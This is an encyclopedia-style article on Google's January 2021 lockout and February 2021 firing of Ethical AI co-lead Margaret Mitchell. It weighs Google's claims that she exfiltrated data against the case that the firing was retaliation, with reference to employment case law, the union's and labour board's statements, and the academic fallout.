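# Google's Lockout and Firing of Margaret Mitchell, January–February 2021

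## What happened between December 2020 and 19 February 2021

Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, founded Google's Ethical AI team and led it jointly with Timnit Gebru from 2018. The team of about a dozen people studied the social harms of artificial intelligence. In January 2021 Google cut off Mitchell's access to its corporate systems, and on 19 February it fired her. Google said she had taken confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. Mitchell and her supporters said Google was punishing her for speaking up about race and gender inequity and about its removal of Gebru roughly eleven weeks earlier.

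### Mitchell and the Ethical AI team

Mitchell came to AI ethics through her work on image captions at Microsoft. In 2015 she was working on Seeing AI, an app that describes the world aloud to blind people, and some of the systems she trained made mistakes that worried her. One labelled a pale-skinned figure a "person" and a dark-skinned figure a "Black person", Simonite reported in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (WIRED, 2021). A system captioned a picture of a burning oil depot "great view". Mitchell moved to Google in 2016 to work on such problems full-time. Her first publication there, on making smile detection work equally well across races and genders, took several rounds of meetings with lawyers.

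Mitchell formed Google's Ethical AI team in late 2017. *From Boggle to Google* (Jana, 2020), a profile on the company's own blog, credited her as the founder. *Google ethical AI group’s turmoil began long before public unravelling* (2021), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, said Google had held up the group as a shining example for more than three years.

Gebru was then at Microsoft and had co-written a 2018 study showing that commercial software for guessing gender from a photograph was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Several women warned her that Google was hostile to women and people of color, and she considered turning the job down until Mitchell offered to make her co-lead. She joined in September 2018. Gebru later told MIT Technology Review (2020) that two months in, Mitchell was about to quit. Around the same time, the two complained to Jeff Dean,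 the head of Google's AI research, about the treatment of women. Mitchell told Dean that unfair performance reviews had held back her pay and promotion, and he eventually let her change supervisors.

The team's best-known product is the model card, a one- or two-page document meant to accompany any trained machine-learning model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A card records who built the model, what uses the builders intended or ruled out, and what data they tested it on. It also reports ethical considerations, caveats, and how well the model performs for different groups of people (for example, by age, sex, skin type or a combination of these). Google's cloud division adopted the format for public disclosure.

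The team also had some influence on products. By raising the issue discreetly, one member helped get gendered pronouns removed from Gmail's suggested replies, which had been defaulting to "he" for engineers. The team's advice helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs with far fewer restrictions. Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for product teams herself because Google did not regularly assign engineers to this work.

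### The Stochastic Parrots paper and Gebru's exit

In September 2020 Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to ask about the ethics of large language models, the text-generating systems that Google was already using in its search engine. Within about a month they had a paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", with Mitchell among the co-authors. It reviewed existing work on the energy that such models consume, the biases they absorb and the difficulty of knowing what is in their enormous training sets. It contained no new experiments, and Mitchell expected readers to find it boring.

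Dean objected in an email to staff that the authors had shared the paper internally only a day before the conference deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that they had ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru disputed the first point. According to CNN Business' *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry*, her team had looked at 140 recent Google papers and found that most had been submitted and approved within a day. As for the second point, papers with missing citations are ordinarily revised rather than withdrawn, and the conference's reviewers later accepted this one.

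On the Thursday before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her until 27 November. Gebru's manager then read her a confidential list of criticisms that he had orders not to hand over. She sent a six-page response and was asked to confirm that she had complied. On 1 December she told Kacholia that she would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave after she had had time to steady her team. She also emailed an internal list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents. Kacholia replied the next day, rejecting the terms and calling her email to the list behavior unfit for a manager. She wrote,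 "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." Dean told staff by email that Google accepted Gebru's "decision to resign". Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints his email in full alongside Gebru's. Gebru told NPR (2020) that she "obviously didn't" resign. She had offered in writing to leave, but the offer was conditional and left the date open, and Google chose to end her employment on 2 December.

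The published paper's author list reflects the dispute. Dean had counted four Google employees among Gebru's co-authors, but Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* cites the paper with only four authors in total, one of them listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outsiders eventually signed a petition supporting Gebru. In December, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised to look into the circumstances of her departure, as Columbia Journalism Review noted. Two weeks after Gebru left, the remaining team members sent Pichai a list of demands, including an apology, a job offer for Gebru and Kacholia's reassignment. Mitchell stayed on as the team's sole lead and criticised the company on Twitter.

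### The lockout

The public first heard of the lockout from Gebru. On Tuesday 19 January 2021 she tweeted that Mitchell's "corp access is now locked" and that Google had told Mitchell to expect this to last "for at least a few days", according to the Bloomberg text in BusinessLIVE's *Google locks out second artificial intelligence researcher* (2021). She also tweeted that Mitchell was "not fired **yet**".

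Axios' *Scoop* then reported Google's confirmation. The company said its security systems had detected an account moving thousands of files out of its network and sharing them with outside accounts. A source told Axios that Mitchell had been using automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

Google's statement gave no calendar dates. It said its systems had detected the transfer "yesterday" and that it had explained this to the employee "earlier today", so both dates depend on when Google issued the statement. Axios placed tweets by Mitchell and Gebru "earlier Tuesday", so its report appears to have gone out late on Tuesday 19 January. Business Insider's *Google says it is investigating an AI ethicist for sharing sensitive documents* (2021) supports that timing. A spokesperson confirmed the lockout to its reporter "late on Tuesday", and the article's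 Indian time stamp of 11:22 on 20 January converts to 9:52 on Tuesday evening in California. If Google issued the statement that Tuesday, it detected the transfer on Monday 18 January and explained this to Mitchell on the 19th.

Simonite dates the suspension to 20 January, though the sentence can also be read as dating Google's announcement. Time zones may explain the difference, since late Tuesday evening in California is already Wednesday in New York. The same discrepancy appears in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (Kahn, 2021), published early on the 20th. Kahn wrote that Gebru had tweeted "yesterday", but the copy of the tweet below is stamped 20 January.

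The day and hour of the lockout are less certain. Google said that its systems lock an account automatically when they detect a problem, which suggests Monday. Business Insider's sources said that managers reprimanded Mitchell on Tuesday and that she lost her access then. Gebru's phrase "now locked" fits Tuesday better. Neither Google nor Mitchell gave a time in that week's reports, and Mitchell did not respond to reporters' requests for comment.

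The lockout lasted until Google fired Mitchell. She could not open her email or calendar, and she later told CNN Business that Google had put her on administrative leave in January. Meanwhile, Google questioned members of her team with little or no notice. Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist in the group, called these meetings "frankly interrogation sessions", relaying how Mitchell and other colleagues had described them.

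The period from 18 January to 19 February lasted 32 days, or about four and a half weeks, though press reports put it at "five weeks". Grant and Bass (2021) wrote "five weeks ago" in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* on 18 February. Taken literally, that would put the lockout on 14 January, before Google says it detected anything. The press figure is probably rounded.

### 17 to 19 February

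On the night of Wednesday 17 February, Bloomberg reported that Google was putting its work on responsible AI under one executive, Marian Croak. Google told its staff the next day. Some of those affected had already found out from the press, and one member of the Ethical AI team complained of being "the last to know", according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*.

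Croak, a vice-president of engineering and one of Google's few Black executives, was known for her work on internet phone calls. She would now lead a new Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise and report to Dean. Ten teams moved under her, including the Ethical AI team, and Kacholia no longer oversaw these researchers. In Google's announcement, *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), Croak said that the field was full of conflict and that she wanted people to talk "in a more diplomatic way".

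Croak's selection drew mixed reactions. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) pointed out that none of her research dealt directly with ethical AI. But she was already familiar with the dispute. She had sat on an internal review panel for sensitive technology, had asked Gebru for a copy of the Stochastic Parrots paper before the dispute began, and in December had gone through the team's demands with them point by point. Hanna had felt those meetings were making progress. Gebru, who had confided in Croak, told VentureBeat that it was "incredibly hurtful" to see her legitimise what Dean and his subordinates had done.

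On Friday 19 February Google told employees that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, which its lawyers had carried out with outside counsel. The company did not publish the findings and declined to describe them to Axios. Staff received an apology from Dean and a list of policy changes. Dean wrote that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", and acknowledged that the episode had led some women and Black employees to question their place at the company. The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021) noted that he did not apologise to Gebru directly.

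The changes partly met Gebru's requests. Google would count progress on diversity in the evaluations of vice-presidents and above, and Axios reported that part of their pay would depend on it. According to a copy of the memo obtained by CNN Business, human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, and the company would more than double the number of staff working to retain employees. Google also promised to streamline its process for publishing research. Gebru had wanted to know who had blocked her paper and why, but none of the reported changes addressed this. She tweeted that Google was now conceding some of the things she had "presumably got fired asking for", without holding anyone accountable.

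When Axios reported the memo, Mitchell was still employed and locked out, and Google would not discuss her status. Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) reports that within hours, on Friday afternoon, she tweeted that she was "in too much pain to articulate much of anything useful" and, a minute later, "I'm fired". Google confirmed the dismissal the same day, citing violations of its code of conduct and security policies. Kahn (2021) reported the confirmation in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* by 7:15 that evening, New York time. None of these reports establishes when Google made the decision, or whether the people who sent Dean's apology that day knew the firing was coming.

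## Google's case: breaches of conduct and security rules

According to Google, an automatic security rule locked Mitchell's account and a month's investigation gave the company good reason to fire her, so neither action required a grudge against her. Google made this case in two short statements, in January and February 2021, with slightly different allegations.

### The two statements

In January, Google said its systems automatically lock an employee's account when there are problems with the login credentials or when the account trips "an automated rule involving the handling of sensitive data". It told Axios that in this instance an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts". In computer security, to exfiltrate data is to move it out of an organisation's systems without permission. When VentureBeat asked whether Mitchell still worked at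 Google, the company sent the same statement.

In its February statement, quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, Google said that after a review of "this manager's conduct" it had confirmed "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, a Reuters report republished by the Business Standard, adds that investigators and a review committee had recommended discipline.

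Google's February statement left out the thousands of files and the external accounts mentioned in January, and added that the files included other employees' private data. The change may be innocent, since an automatic alert records how many files were moved and where they went, while investigators learn what the files contain by opening them. But Google might also have dropped the external accounts because they turned out to be Mitchell's own, or the number because few of the files mattered. It neither withdrew the January claim nor explained the change.

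Google's phrase "external accounts" covers sending files to a rival or a reporter as well as sending them to oneself, which is a very different act. Axios paraphrased the phrase as people outside the company, but a personal email address or a private cloud folder is also external to Google's corporate systems, and one person can own several such accounts.

### What is strong in Google's account

The automatic rule supports Google's case on timing. On Tuesday, the day the lockout became public, Mitchell had tweeted that Pichai's planned meeting with leaders of historically Black colleges looked like tokenism. If the system detected the transfer on Monday, as Google's statement implies, the tweet cannot have triggered the alert. She had been criticising the company since December, but an automated rule about sensitive data would not respond to criticism.

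This argument applies only to the initial lockout. People certainly made the later decisions to keep Mitchell out for a month and then dismiss her. If Business Insider's sources were right about the reprimand on Tuesday, a person may also have decided to lock the account after an automated alert.

The allegation about colleagues' data is harder to answer. A team leader's mailbox ordinarily holds performance reviews, discussions of pay and complaints made in confidence. The employees had not agreed to let copies leave the company, and their interest in privacy does not depend on why Mitchell wanted the material. Google could not have known her motive when the alert came in. A security rule with an exemption for good motives would do little to stop people who merely claimed to have them.

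Google's confidentiality rules predated the dispute. The September 2014 version of Google's *Code of Conduct* barred staff from disclosing confidential information outside the company "without authorization". If a project required disclosure, it had to be on a need-to-know basis and under a non-disclosure agreement. Employees could be fired for breaking the code. The version last updated in January 2024 has the same penalty and similar limits on disclosure. It also requires employees to access colleagues' personal data "only in line with local law and Google internal policies", and it allows the company to read communications on its systems when it suspects misconduct. The 2014 code had a section on employee data too. Because such rules were in place both before and after early 2021, the code in force then very probably contained them, though its exact wording may have differed.

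Google had also been tightening access to information before Gebru's exit, and many employees resented it. Fortune (2019) reported that when Kent Walker, a senior executive, defended a "need-to-know" policy for sensitive data, one employee called it "a total collapse of Google culture". Some programmers built a tool that let colleagues automatically email Walker whenever they opened a document.

Mitchell's side can also cite the code. Both versions prohibit retaliation against a worker who reports a possible violation and urge employees to speak up if they think the company is falling short. Google promised to add guiding principles to the code in *Building on our Workplace Commitments* (2020), published four months before the lockout. The 2024 text includes one on applying policies "consistently regardless of who is involved", but it is unclear whether Google had added it by February 2021.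 The right to report wrongdoing does not include a right to take copies, however, and the clauses on confidential information make no exception for collecting evidence.

### What the script searched

Mitchell used an automated script, a short program that carries out a repetitive task, to go through email. The accounts of what it searched come almost entirely from unnamed people, and they differ:

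- In January Axios' source described a search of Mitchell's own messages.
- In February Axios cited a source who described an effort to search "corporate correspondence" for evidence supporting Gebru's claims.
- In June Simonite, citing sources inside Google, wrote that the script retrieved notes Mitchell had kept in her corporate Gmail account about allegedly discriminatory incidents.

Only Kahn attributed the account of scanning emails to Mitchell herself, and he did not quote her directly. She did not respond to Reuters on the day of the firing, so it is unclear whether he got it from her or from the earlier reports.

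The three versions describe different degrees of intrusion. Notes that Mitchell wrote are her own record of events, even if Google owns the server. Her messages would include things other people had written to her. "Corporate correspondence" could be a vaguer term for the same mailbox, or it could mean mail she was never supposed to see, which is the only reading that involves snooping.

All three descriptions are compatible with Google's February allegation, however. Notes on discrimination at work often name colleagues and describe their pay or treatment, so even the mildest version could involve private data. It could also involve many files if the script saved each email separately. Searching a mailbox is not exfiltration, so Google's charge depends on what Mitchell did with the results, and none of the three descriptions mentions her sending anything anywhere.

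Google withheld details that could have settled much of this. It did not publish the files or a list of them, identify the external accounts, name the clauses it said Mitchell had broken, or release the review. It also did not say who sat on the committee or whether the committee had heard her side. Research director Zoubin Ghahramani and a company lawyer told her team of the firing at a hastily called meeting. A person familiar with the meeting told Reuters, in the report carried by The Business Standard, that they gave little explanation. Google had a fair reason to withhold the files, since releasing them would have exposed the same private data again. But it could have said, without exposing any colleagues, whether anyone other than Mitchell received them.

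### Copying documents as evidence

The main reply to Google is that Mitchell was documenting discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US federal law against race and sex discrimination at work, forbids employers to punish people for opposing such discrimination. But it protects only opposition that is carried out reasonably, and courts have often found that taking confidential documents is not reasonable.

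The leading case for California, Google's home state, is the Ninth Circuit's *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter Company* (1996). Dennis O'Day, a 46-year-old engineer, believed that his employer had denied him a promotion because of his age. That evening he went back to the plant and searched his supervisor's desk. He found a file marked "personal/sensitive", photocopied a list ranking employees for layoff, and later showed it to a colleague who was due to lose his job. The company laid O'Day off a month later, and he sued. When the company learned of the copying during the lawsuit, it changed his layoff to a termination.

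O'Day argued that he was preserving evidence. The company did regularly destroy personnel papers, and the handwritten list no longer existed by the time of the lawsuit. The judges accepted that his interest in preserving evidence was legitimate but weighed it against the employer's interest in an orderly workplace. They ruled that the law against retaliation did not protect him, because he had rummaged through confidential files and shown them to a co-worker. They also saw no reason for him to collect evidence about layoffs when he had only lost a promotion.

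Under the ruling, misconduct that a company discovers later can limit what a victim of discrimination recovers, but it does not excuse the discrimination. To limit the award, the employer must show that it would have fired the employee for the misconduct, not just that it could have. Google gave the file transfer as its reason from the start, so this part of the ruling would not apply directly, but the same distinction would matter in any argument over whether the transfer was the real reason. The best evidence would be how Google had treated other managers who sent similar files outside the company, and Google has published nothing on that.

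The Sixth Circuit's *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008) offers a more detailed test. It would not bind a court in California, but it draws together the earlier cases, including O'Day's. Kathleen Niswander, an insurance claims adjuster, had joined a class action accusing her employer of paying women less. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she had none about pay, so she sent them other papers to help her remember incidents of retaliation. These included claim files with policyholders' personal information. The company fired her for breaching its privacy policy, and she lost her case. The court used six factors to assess whether handing over the documents was reasonable. The table compares these factors with what is public about Mitchell's files.

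| Factor | What is public | What a court would still need |
|---|---|---|
| How the employee obtained the documents | A script searched email; sources differ on whose | Whether everything came from Mitchell's own mailbox |
| Who received them | "Multiple external accounts" | Who owned the accounts |
| How confidential they were, and how relevant to the claim | Google alleged business-sensitive documents and private data; sources described a search for evidence of discrimination | The files, and the share of them that concerned discrimination |
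| Why the employee handed them over | Sources said the search was meant to support Gebru's claims | Whether a lawyer or a legal proceeding had called for them |
| How far the employer's privacy policy reached | The code restricts disclosure of confidential information | The security policies that Google cited |
| Whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without a breach | Mitchell had reportedly kept notes | Whether she could have kept them safe any other way |

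On the last factor, the judges faulted Niswander because she could have written notes of the incidents instead of passing on customers' files. If Simonite's sources were right, Mitchell had written such notes and was retrieving them. But she had kept them in an account that Google controlled, and she had reason to worry about losing them, since Gebru had lost access to her own account in December. Google could reply that a lawyer's letter telling the company to preserve the evidence would have protected it without any copying. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Is employee copying of documents protected activity or unlawful stealing?* (2018), written from the employer's side, recommends that route. It also concedes that employees have a stronger case if they copy only documents about the alleged discrimination or send them straight to a lawyer. Thousands of files would be hard to fit within the first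 exception unless most were notes or emails about the alleged discrimination.

Judges disagree about how much it should matter that an employee could have preserved evidence without breaking the rules. In *Niswander*, Judge McKeague wrote separately that an employee who has such an alternative must use it. Judge Gilman, who wrote the main opinion, did not accept that rule. He thought a breach could be reasonable if an employee believed she was facing discrimination and took confidential papers to a lawyer for advice. The Eighth Circuit had let such an employee's retaliation claim go forward in *Kempcke v. Monsanto* (1998). Kempcke came across documents on his company computer that seemed to reveal a plan to push out older managers, gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them. It helped him that he had found the documents by accident. Mitchell wrote a program to look for hers, and the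 *Niswander* judges did not treat a deliberate search as innocent, even a search of papers the employee already had at home.

Even if every external account was Mitchell's own, that might not help her much. *Final Score*, a post on an employment lawyer's blog, The Employer Handbook, describes a woman who forwarded confidential documents to herself, purportedly to preserve evidence for a former colleague's age-discrimination suit. Her employer fired her, and she lost her retaliation claim in the Sixth Circuit. The post notes that New Jersey is more lenient. In *Laughlin v. Metropolitan Wash. Airports Authority* (1997), a case in the Eastern District of Virginia, an employee copied papers from her boss's desk and sent them to a friend who had resigned. That case would be the closer comparison if Mitchell had sent files to Gebru, but no report names Gebru as a recipient.

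Under *Niswander*, Google could also defeat a claim of pretext if it honestly believed, after a reasonably informed and considered decision, that Mitchell had broken the rules, even if that belief was wrong. Google's internal review would therefore be its most important evidence, and Mitchell's lawyers would want to know who carried it out and what they read. Her lawyers could also argue that her complaints and public criticism were protected regardless of how a court viewed the copying. The *Niswander* judges counted complaints to managers, unions and newspapers as forms of opposition that the law can protect.

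There are no reports of a court applying either test to Mitchell. Her lawyers put out a press release about the firing, but Simonite, writing almost four months after the firing, mentions no lawsuit. News reports from the day of the firing don't mention a complaint to a government agency or a settlement, though a private settlement might never have become public.

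## The case that the firing was retaliation

Mitchell and her supporters said that Google fired her for speaking up. That could be true even if she broke the rules on data, because a company may punish misconduct more harshly when the employee is a critic. Under Title VII, Mitchell would have to show that Google would have kept her on if she had never complained of discrimination. California law requires only that the complaint be a substantial reason for the firing, even if there were others.

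### Mitchell's complaints

Thousands of Google employees walked out in November 2018 to protest against how the company treated women. The New York Times had revealed that one executive, whom an employee had accused of sexual harassment, left with a $90 million severance package. Gebru, two months into her job, joined the walkout and wrote on an internal mailing list about "toxic men" and the lack of women in senior posts. Dean and a human resources representative called her in for a brief meeting, according to Simonite. Soon afterwards she and Mitchell took their complaints to Dean together, over a lunch that both women were too anxious to eat. Mitchell objected to performance reviews that described her as uncollaborative. Gebru said that a man with less experience had recently joined at a more senior level.

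Dean's response does not look like retaliation. Google promoted Gebru, though she doubted its explanation that the hiring committee had not seen her full résumé, and Mitchell got a new supervisor. The meetings took place about two years before the lockout, and such a long gap makes revenge a less likely motive. But they do show that Dean knew early on that Mitchell was alleging unfair treatment.

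In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and two others circulated an internal document about the treatment of women in Google's research teams. It described women as "punching bags" and said senior managers dismissed remarks about inequality as "temper tantrums". Mitchell also believed that colleagues were shutting her out. She compared how likely she was not to be invited to a meeting she should attend with how likely a male colleague was to be invited. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other teams working on responsible AI attended, but nobody from the Ethical AI team was invited.

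Complaining could also lead to legal costs. Gebru and another woman had warned Dean about past accusations of sexual harassment against a male researcher. After he left Google, his lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own counsel. The lawyers they hired told Google that it had a duty to represent its employees. Google told Bloomberg that it began investigating the man as soon as it received reports about him.

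After Gebru's exit, Mitchell's criticism became more public and included Dean's handling of the affair. She had a personal stake as a co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, and had told executives that publishing it would support Google's claim that it could police itself. Her team's December demands to Pichai went beyond an apology to include Gebru's return at a higher level, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*.

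On the day of the lockout, Mitchell emailed Google's press team about Gebru's firing, and she later published the email. By 19 February, she had pinned a tweet linking to a document, apparently the same email. Kahn reported that she argued in the document that racism and sexism at Google were the root cause of Gebru's firing.

Title VII protects employees who oppose discrimination against a colleague, within limits on how they do so, but it would not protect a complaint that Google had suppressed inconvenient research. Mitchell was making both complaints, and a manager might have resented either one.

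### What Mitchell and her supporters said

Gebru tweeted on the Tuesday evening that Google had locked Mitchell out in the same way it froze Gebru's own account before firing her, according to VentureBeat's *Google targets AI ethics lead Margaret Mitchell after firing Timnit Gebru*. She also wrote that she had not seen a company with "this little shame in a while", as CNET's *Google cuts corporate access of AI researcher following Timnit Gebru dustup* (2021) reported. A month later she tweeted that Google had emailed news of the firing to Mitchell's personal address, and added, "To the VPs at google, I pity you."

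Hanna accused Google of a double standard and of running a "smear campaign" against Mitchell and Gebru. The National's *Google fires another AI researcher despite outcry of staff* (2021), a longer version of the Bloomberg report, quotes her tweet calling Google "a breeding ground to abusers" that forces out people who defend their friends against discrimination. The article took this as an allusion to the allegations of sexual misconduct against former executives. The $90 million severance lends some support to her criticism of Google's priorities, but it is weaker evidence of why Google fired Mitchell, because the allegations against those executives had nothing to do with data.

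On the day she was fired, Mitchell tweeted that firing Gebru had "created a domino effect of trauma" for her and the team, and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". This claim is broader than legal retaliation because it covers the whole team, and their distress as well as their complaints. Her lawyers' press release was closer to the legal claim. Simonite reported that it said Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity". Neither her tweet nor that line from the release disputes that she moved files out of the company.

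### The union and Google's January statement

Mitchell was one of about 700 members of the Alphabet Workers Union. The day after the lockout became public, the union issued *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021), which described her suspension and Gebru's firing as an attack on people trying to make Google's technology more ethical. The union said the targeting of the team's leaders called Google's commitment to ethics into question "regardless of the outcome of the company's investigation". That position was prudent because the union could not yet know what the files contained, but it means the statement offers no evidence about whether the security charge was true.

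More specifically, the union argued that Google typically refuses to comment on personnel matters, but in what it told Axios had attacked Mitchell's reputation with claims that it was supposedly still investigating.

The statement partly supports this criticism. Google referred only to "an account" and "the employee", but it was answering questions about Mitchell, so readers knew whom it meant. It presented the transfer as a fact, while a representative said the company was still gathering "additional details". Clearing Mitchell after such a public accusation would have embarrassed Google, and the people reviewing her conduct may have felt that pressure.

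Google did have a reason to comment publicly on the lockout. Gebru had already announced it on Twitter, and silence would have encouraged people to assume that Google was punishing Mitchell for her criticism. Google had also broken its usual silence in December to discuss Gebru's exit, when it released Dean's email about the paper. This makes it less likely that Google singled Mitchell out, but it also suggests that the company treated her team differently from others. Google could still have left out the accusation and said only that a security rule had locked an account pending a review.

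### What the timing shows

In January people speculated that Google was punishing Mitchell for a tweet about Pichai, Techzine reported. The tweet grew out of a dispute with April Curley, a diversity recruiter at Google for six years, who said the company had fired her for raising concerns about its record on race and gender. Her posts led HBCU20x20, an organisation that connects students at historically Black colleges with employers, to cancel an agreement with Google. Pichai then arranged to meet leaders of these colleges on 29 January, Kahn reported. Mitchell tweeted that a company with a record of "alienating Black women" could try to undo the damage or "try to find more Black people to like you (the tokenism approach)".

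The tweet probably came too late to explain the security alert, which Google appears to date to the Monday in its statement. Engadget's *Google is investigating an AI researcher over the handling of sensitive data* (2021) reproduces the tweet with Tuesday's date. Mitchell could hardly have posted it much earlier, since the news of Pichai's meeting emerged only that day, according to VentureBeat. The tweet could have caused the alert only if Google invented the alert or gave it a false date, and none of the reports offers evidence of either.

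The tweet might still have influenced the managers who, according to Business Insider's sources, reprimanded Mitchell on Tuesday. She also wrote to the press team that day, but it is unclear whether this was before or after she lost access, so the timing cannot show that her criticism led to the lockout.

Her criticism could more easily have affected the firing. Google had a month to choose between dismissal and a lesser penalty, and during that time Mitchell was publicly accusing it of discrimination. But the timing is weaker evidence than it would be if she had complained only once. She had been criticising Google since December, so any firing date would have fallen soon after a complaint. The file transfer was also recent, so the timing fits both explanations.

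Google fired Mitchell on 19 February, the day of Dean's apology, but the timing is also weak evidence of retaliation. Mitchell's supporters could see the firing as a way to remove the remaining critic while announcing that the problem was solved. But a company trying to regain its researchers' trust had good reason not to fire her that day. Poor coordination, or an investigation with its own timetable, would explain the date just as well.

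At an all-hands meeting after the firing, Dean said of the breakdown of trust with researchers, "I take some amount of responsibility." He also said he was not seeking to "punish anyone", but he was talking about the reorganisation under Croak, not denying that Google had punished Mitchell.

Knowing who decided to fire Mitchell would reveal more about the motive than the timing does. Dean knew about her complaints, but no one has reported that he made the decision or advised the review committee. Committee members who saw only records of the transfer could have recommended discipline without hostility towards her. The case for retaliation would be stronger if managers she had accused had chosen what the committee saw, or had pressed for dismissal when others thought a warning was enough.

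### The labour board's complaint

Google already faced an official accusation of retaliation when it locked Mitchell out. In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise, filed a complaint alleging that Google had illegally surveilled, interrogated and fired activist employees. CJR's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) quotes the board's charge that Google had been "interfering with, restraining, and coercing employees". Google had fired the employees about a year before the complaint. According to CNET, they had been preparing a response after Google brought in a consulting firm known for working against unions.

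Google's defence in that case, that the employees had violated its data policies, resembles its explanation for firing Mitchell. The board replied that some of those policies were unlawful. Employers may protect confidential information, but a rule can be so broad that it stops workers from discussing their conditions or organising. A company can also enforce a lawful rule selectively. If the board was right, a breach of Google's data rules was not always a neutral reason to fire someone.

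But the board's lawyers have to prove the accusations in a complaint, and no judge had ruled on this one when Google fired Mitchell. Google could also cite the earlier firings in its defence, as evidence that it punished data breaches strictly whoever committed them. The two cases cannot show whether it did, because the employees it fired in 2019 were activists and so was Mitchell. It would still be more useful to compare her with managers who sent out similar files, especially any who had never criticised the company.

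The law behind the complaint probably did not protect Mitchell either. The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others on the employer's behalf. Google called Mitchell "this manager", and she led a team, though her status would depend more on her actual authority than on her title. Union membership would not have changed it. The exceptions are narrow. One covers a supervisor who is fired for refusing to violate the Act on the employer's behalf.

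Members of her team who did not supervise anyone had more protection, and many of them belonged to the union. Google could lawfully question them about a suspected data breach, but questions about their union activity might have been illegal. Hanna's description of the meetings as "interrogation sessions" does not show which kind Google asked.

In Mitchell's case, the labour board's complaint is at most evidence of how Google treated critics. She would have had a stronger legal claim under Title VII, which also protects managers.

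## Consequences for Google and Mitchell's move to Hugging Face

Google was already losing staff and goodwill over its treatment of Gebru when it fired Mitchell on 19 February. David Baker, a director who had worked there for 16 years, had quit over it. So had Vinesh Kannan, a software developer who, according to Silicon Republic, was also protesting the company's treatment of April Curley, a diversity recruiter. Nine Democrats in Congress had written to Pichai to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. The effects of the two cases are harder to separate after Mitchell's firing, because most of those who protested named both women.

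### Lost sponsorship and refused grants

The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which had accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper, acted first. Google had sponsored it every year since it began in 2018. On Friday 26 February, a week after the firing, a member of its program committee tweeted that the conference would pause its sponsorship relationship with Google. Collective Action in Tech (2021) gives the same date for the decision. Michael Ekstrand, the sponsorship co-chair, confirmed the pause soon afterwards in an email that VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* quotes. He wrote that the executive committee had concluded that having Google as a sponsor in 2021 "would not be in the best interests of the community" and would impede the conference's strategic plan.

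Ekstrand's explanation mentions neither woman, but the timing suggests that Mitchell's firing prompted the decision. The conference kept Google as a sponsor for almost three months after Gebru's exit, then dropped it within a week of Mitchell's firing. However, the 2021 meeting was about to start, so the committee may have needed to decide by then anyway. Gebru had co-founded the conference, and Mitchell was one of its program co-chairs. Ekstrand said that Gebru had no part in the decision, but it is unclear whether Mitchell did. The conference still had a tie to Google because DeepMind, another Google company, was also a sponsor.

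Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, applied for a Google Research Scholar award in late November 2020. He did so because he thought Google was building a strong ethical AI team, according to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a copy of a CNN Business report. (Simonite puts the application in December, but Stark's reason makes more sense if he applied before Gebru's exit.) His project would have examined how companies deploy software that supposedly detects emotions. Google offered him $60,000 on 10 March, but he declined "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell, their teammates", and others in similar situations. He was open to working with Google again if its leaders addressed the harm they had caused.

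A Google spokesperson said the company had given more than 6,500 academic grants in 15 years and that Stark was the first person to turn one down. Stark's department had enough money for him to do without the grant, and he acknowledged that many people could not afford to refuse one.

Two other academics told CNN Business that they were pulling back from Google. Vijay Chidambaram, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had received $30,000 from the company in 2018, said he could no longer accept its money. Hadas Kress-Gazit, a robotics professor at Cornell, withdrew from an invitation-only Google event in March. Google had invited her in January, after Gebru's exit, and she grew more reluctant as the event approached. She called the treatment of Gebru and Mitchell "a real fiasco" and complained that nobody had apologised to them.

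On 10 May three organisations that support under-represented groups in AI ended their sponsorship relationship with Google. In their joint statement, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and Curley. They said the break would last until Google addressed the harm it had done by "undermining both inclusion and critical research". They also invited Google's leaders to a meeting and asked them to allow research critical of the company's products.

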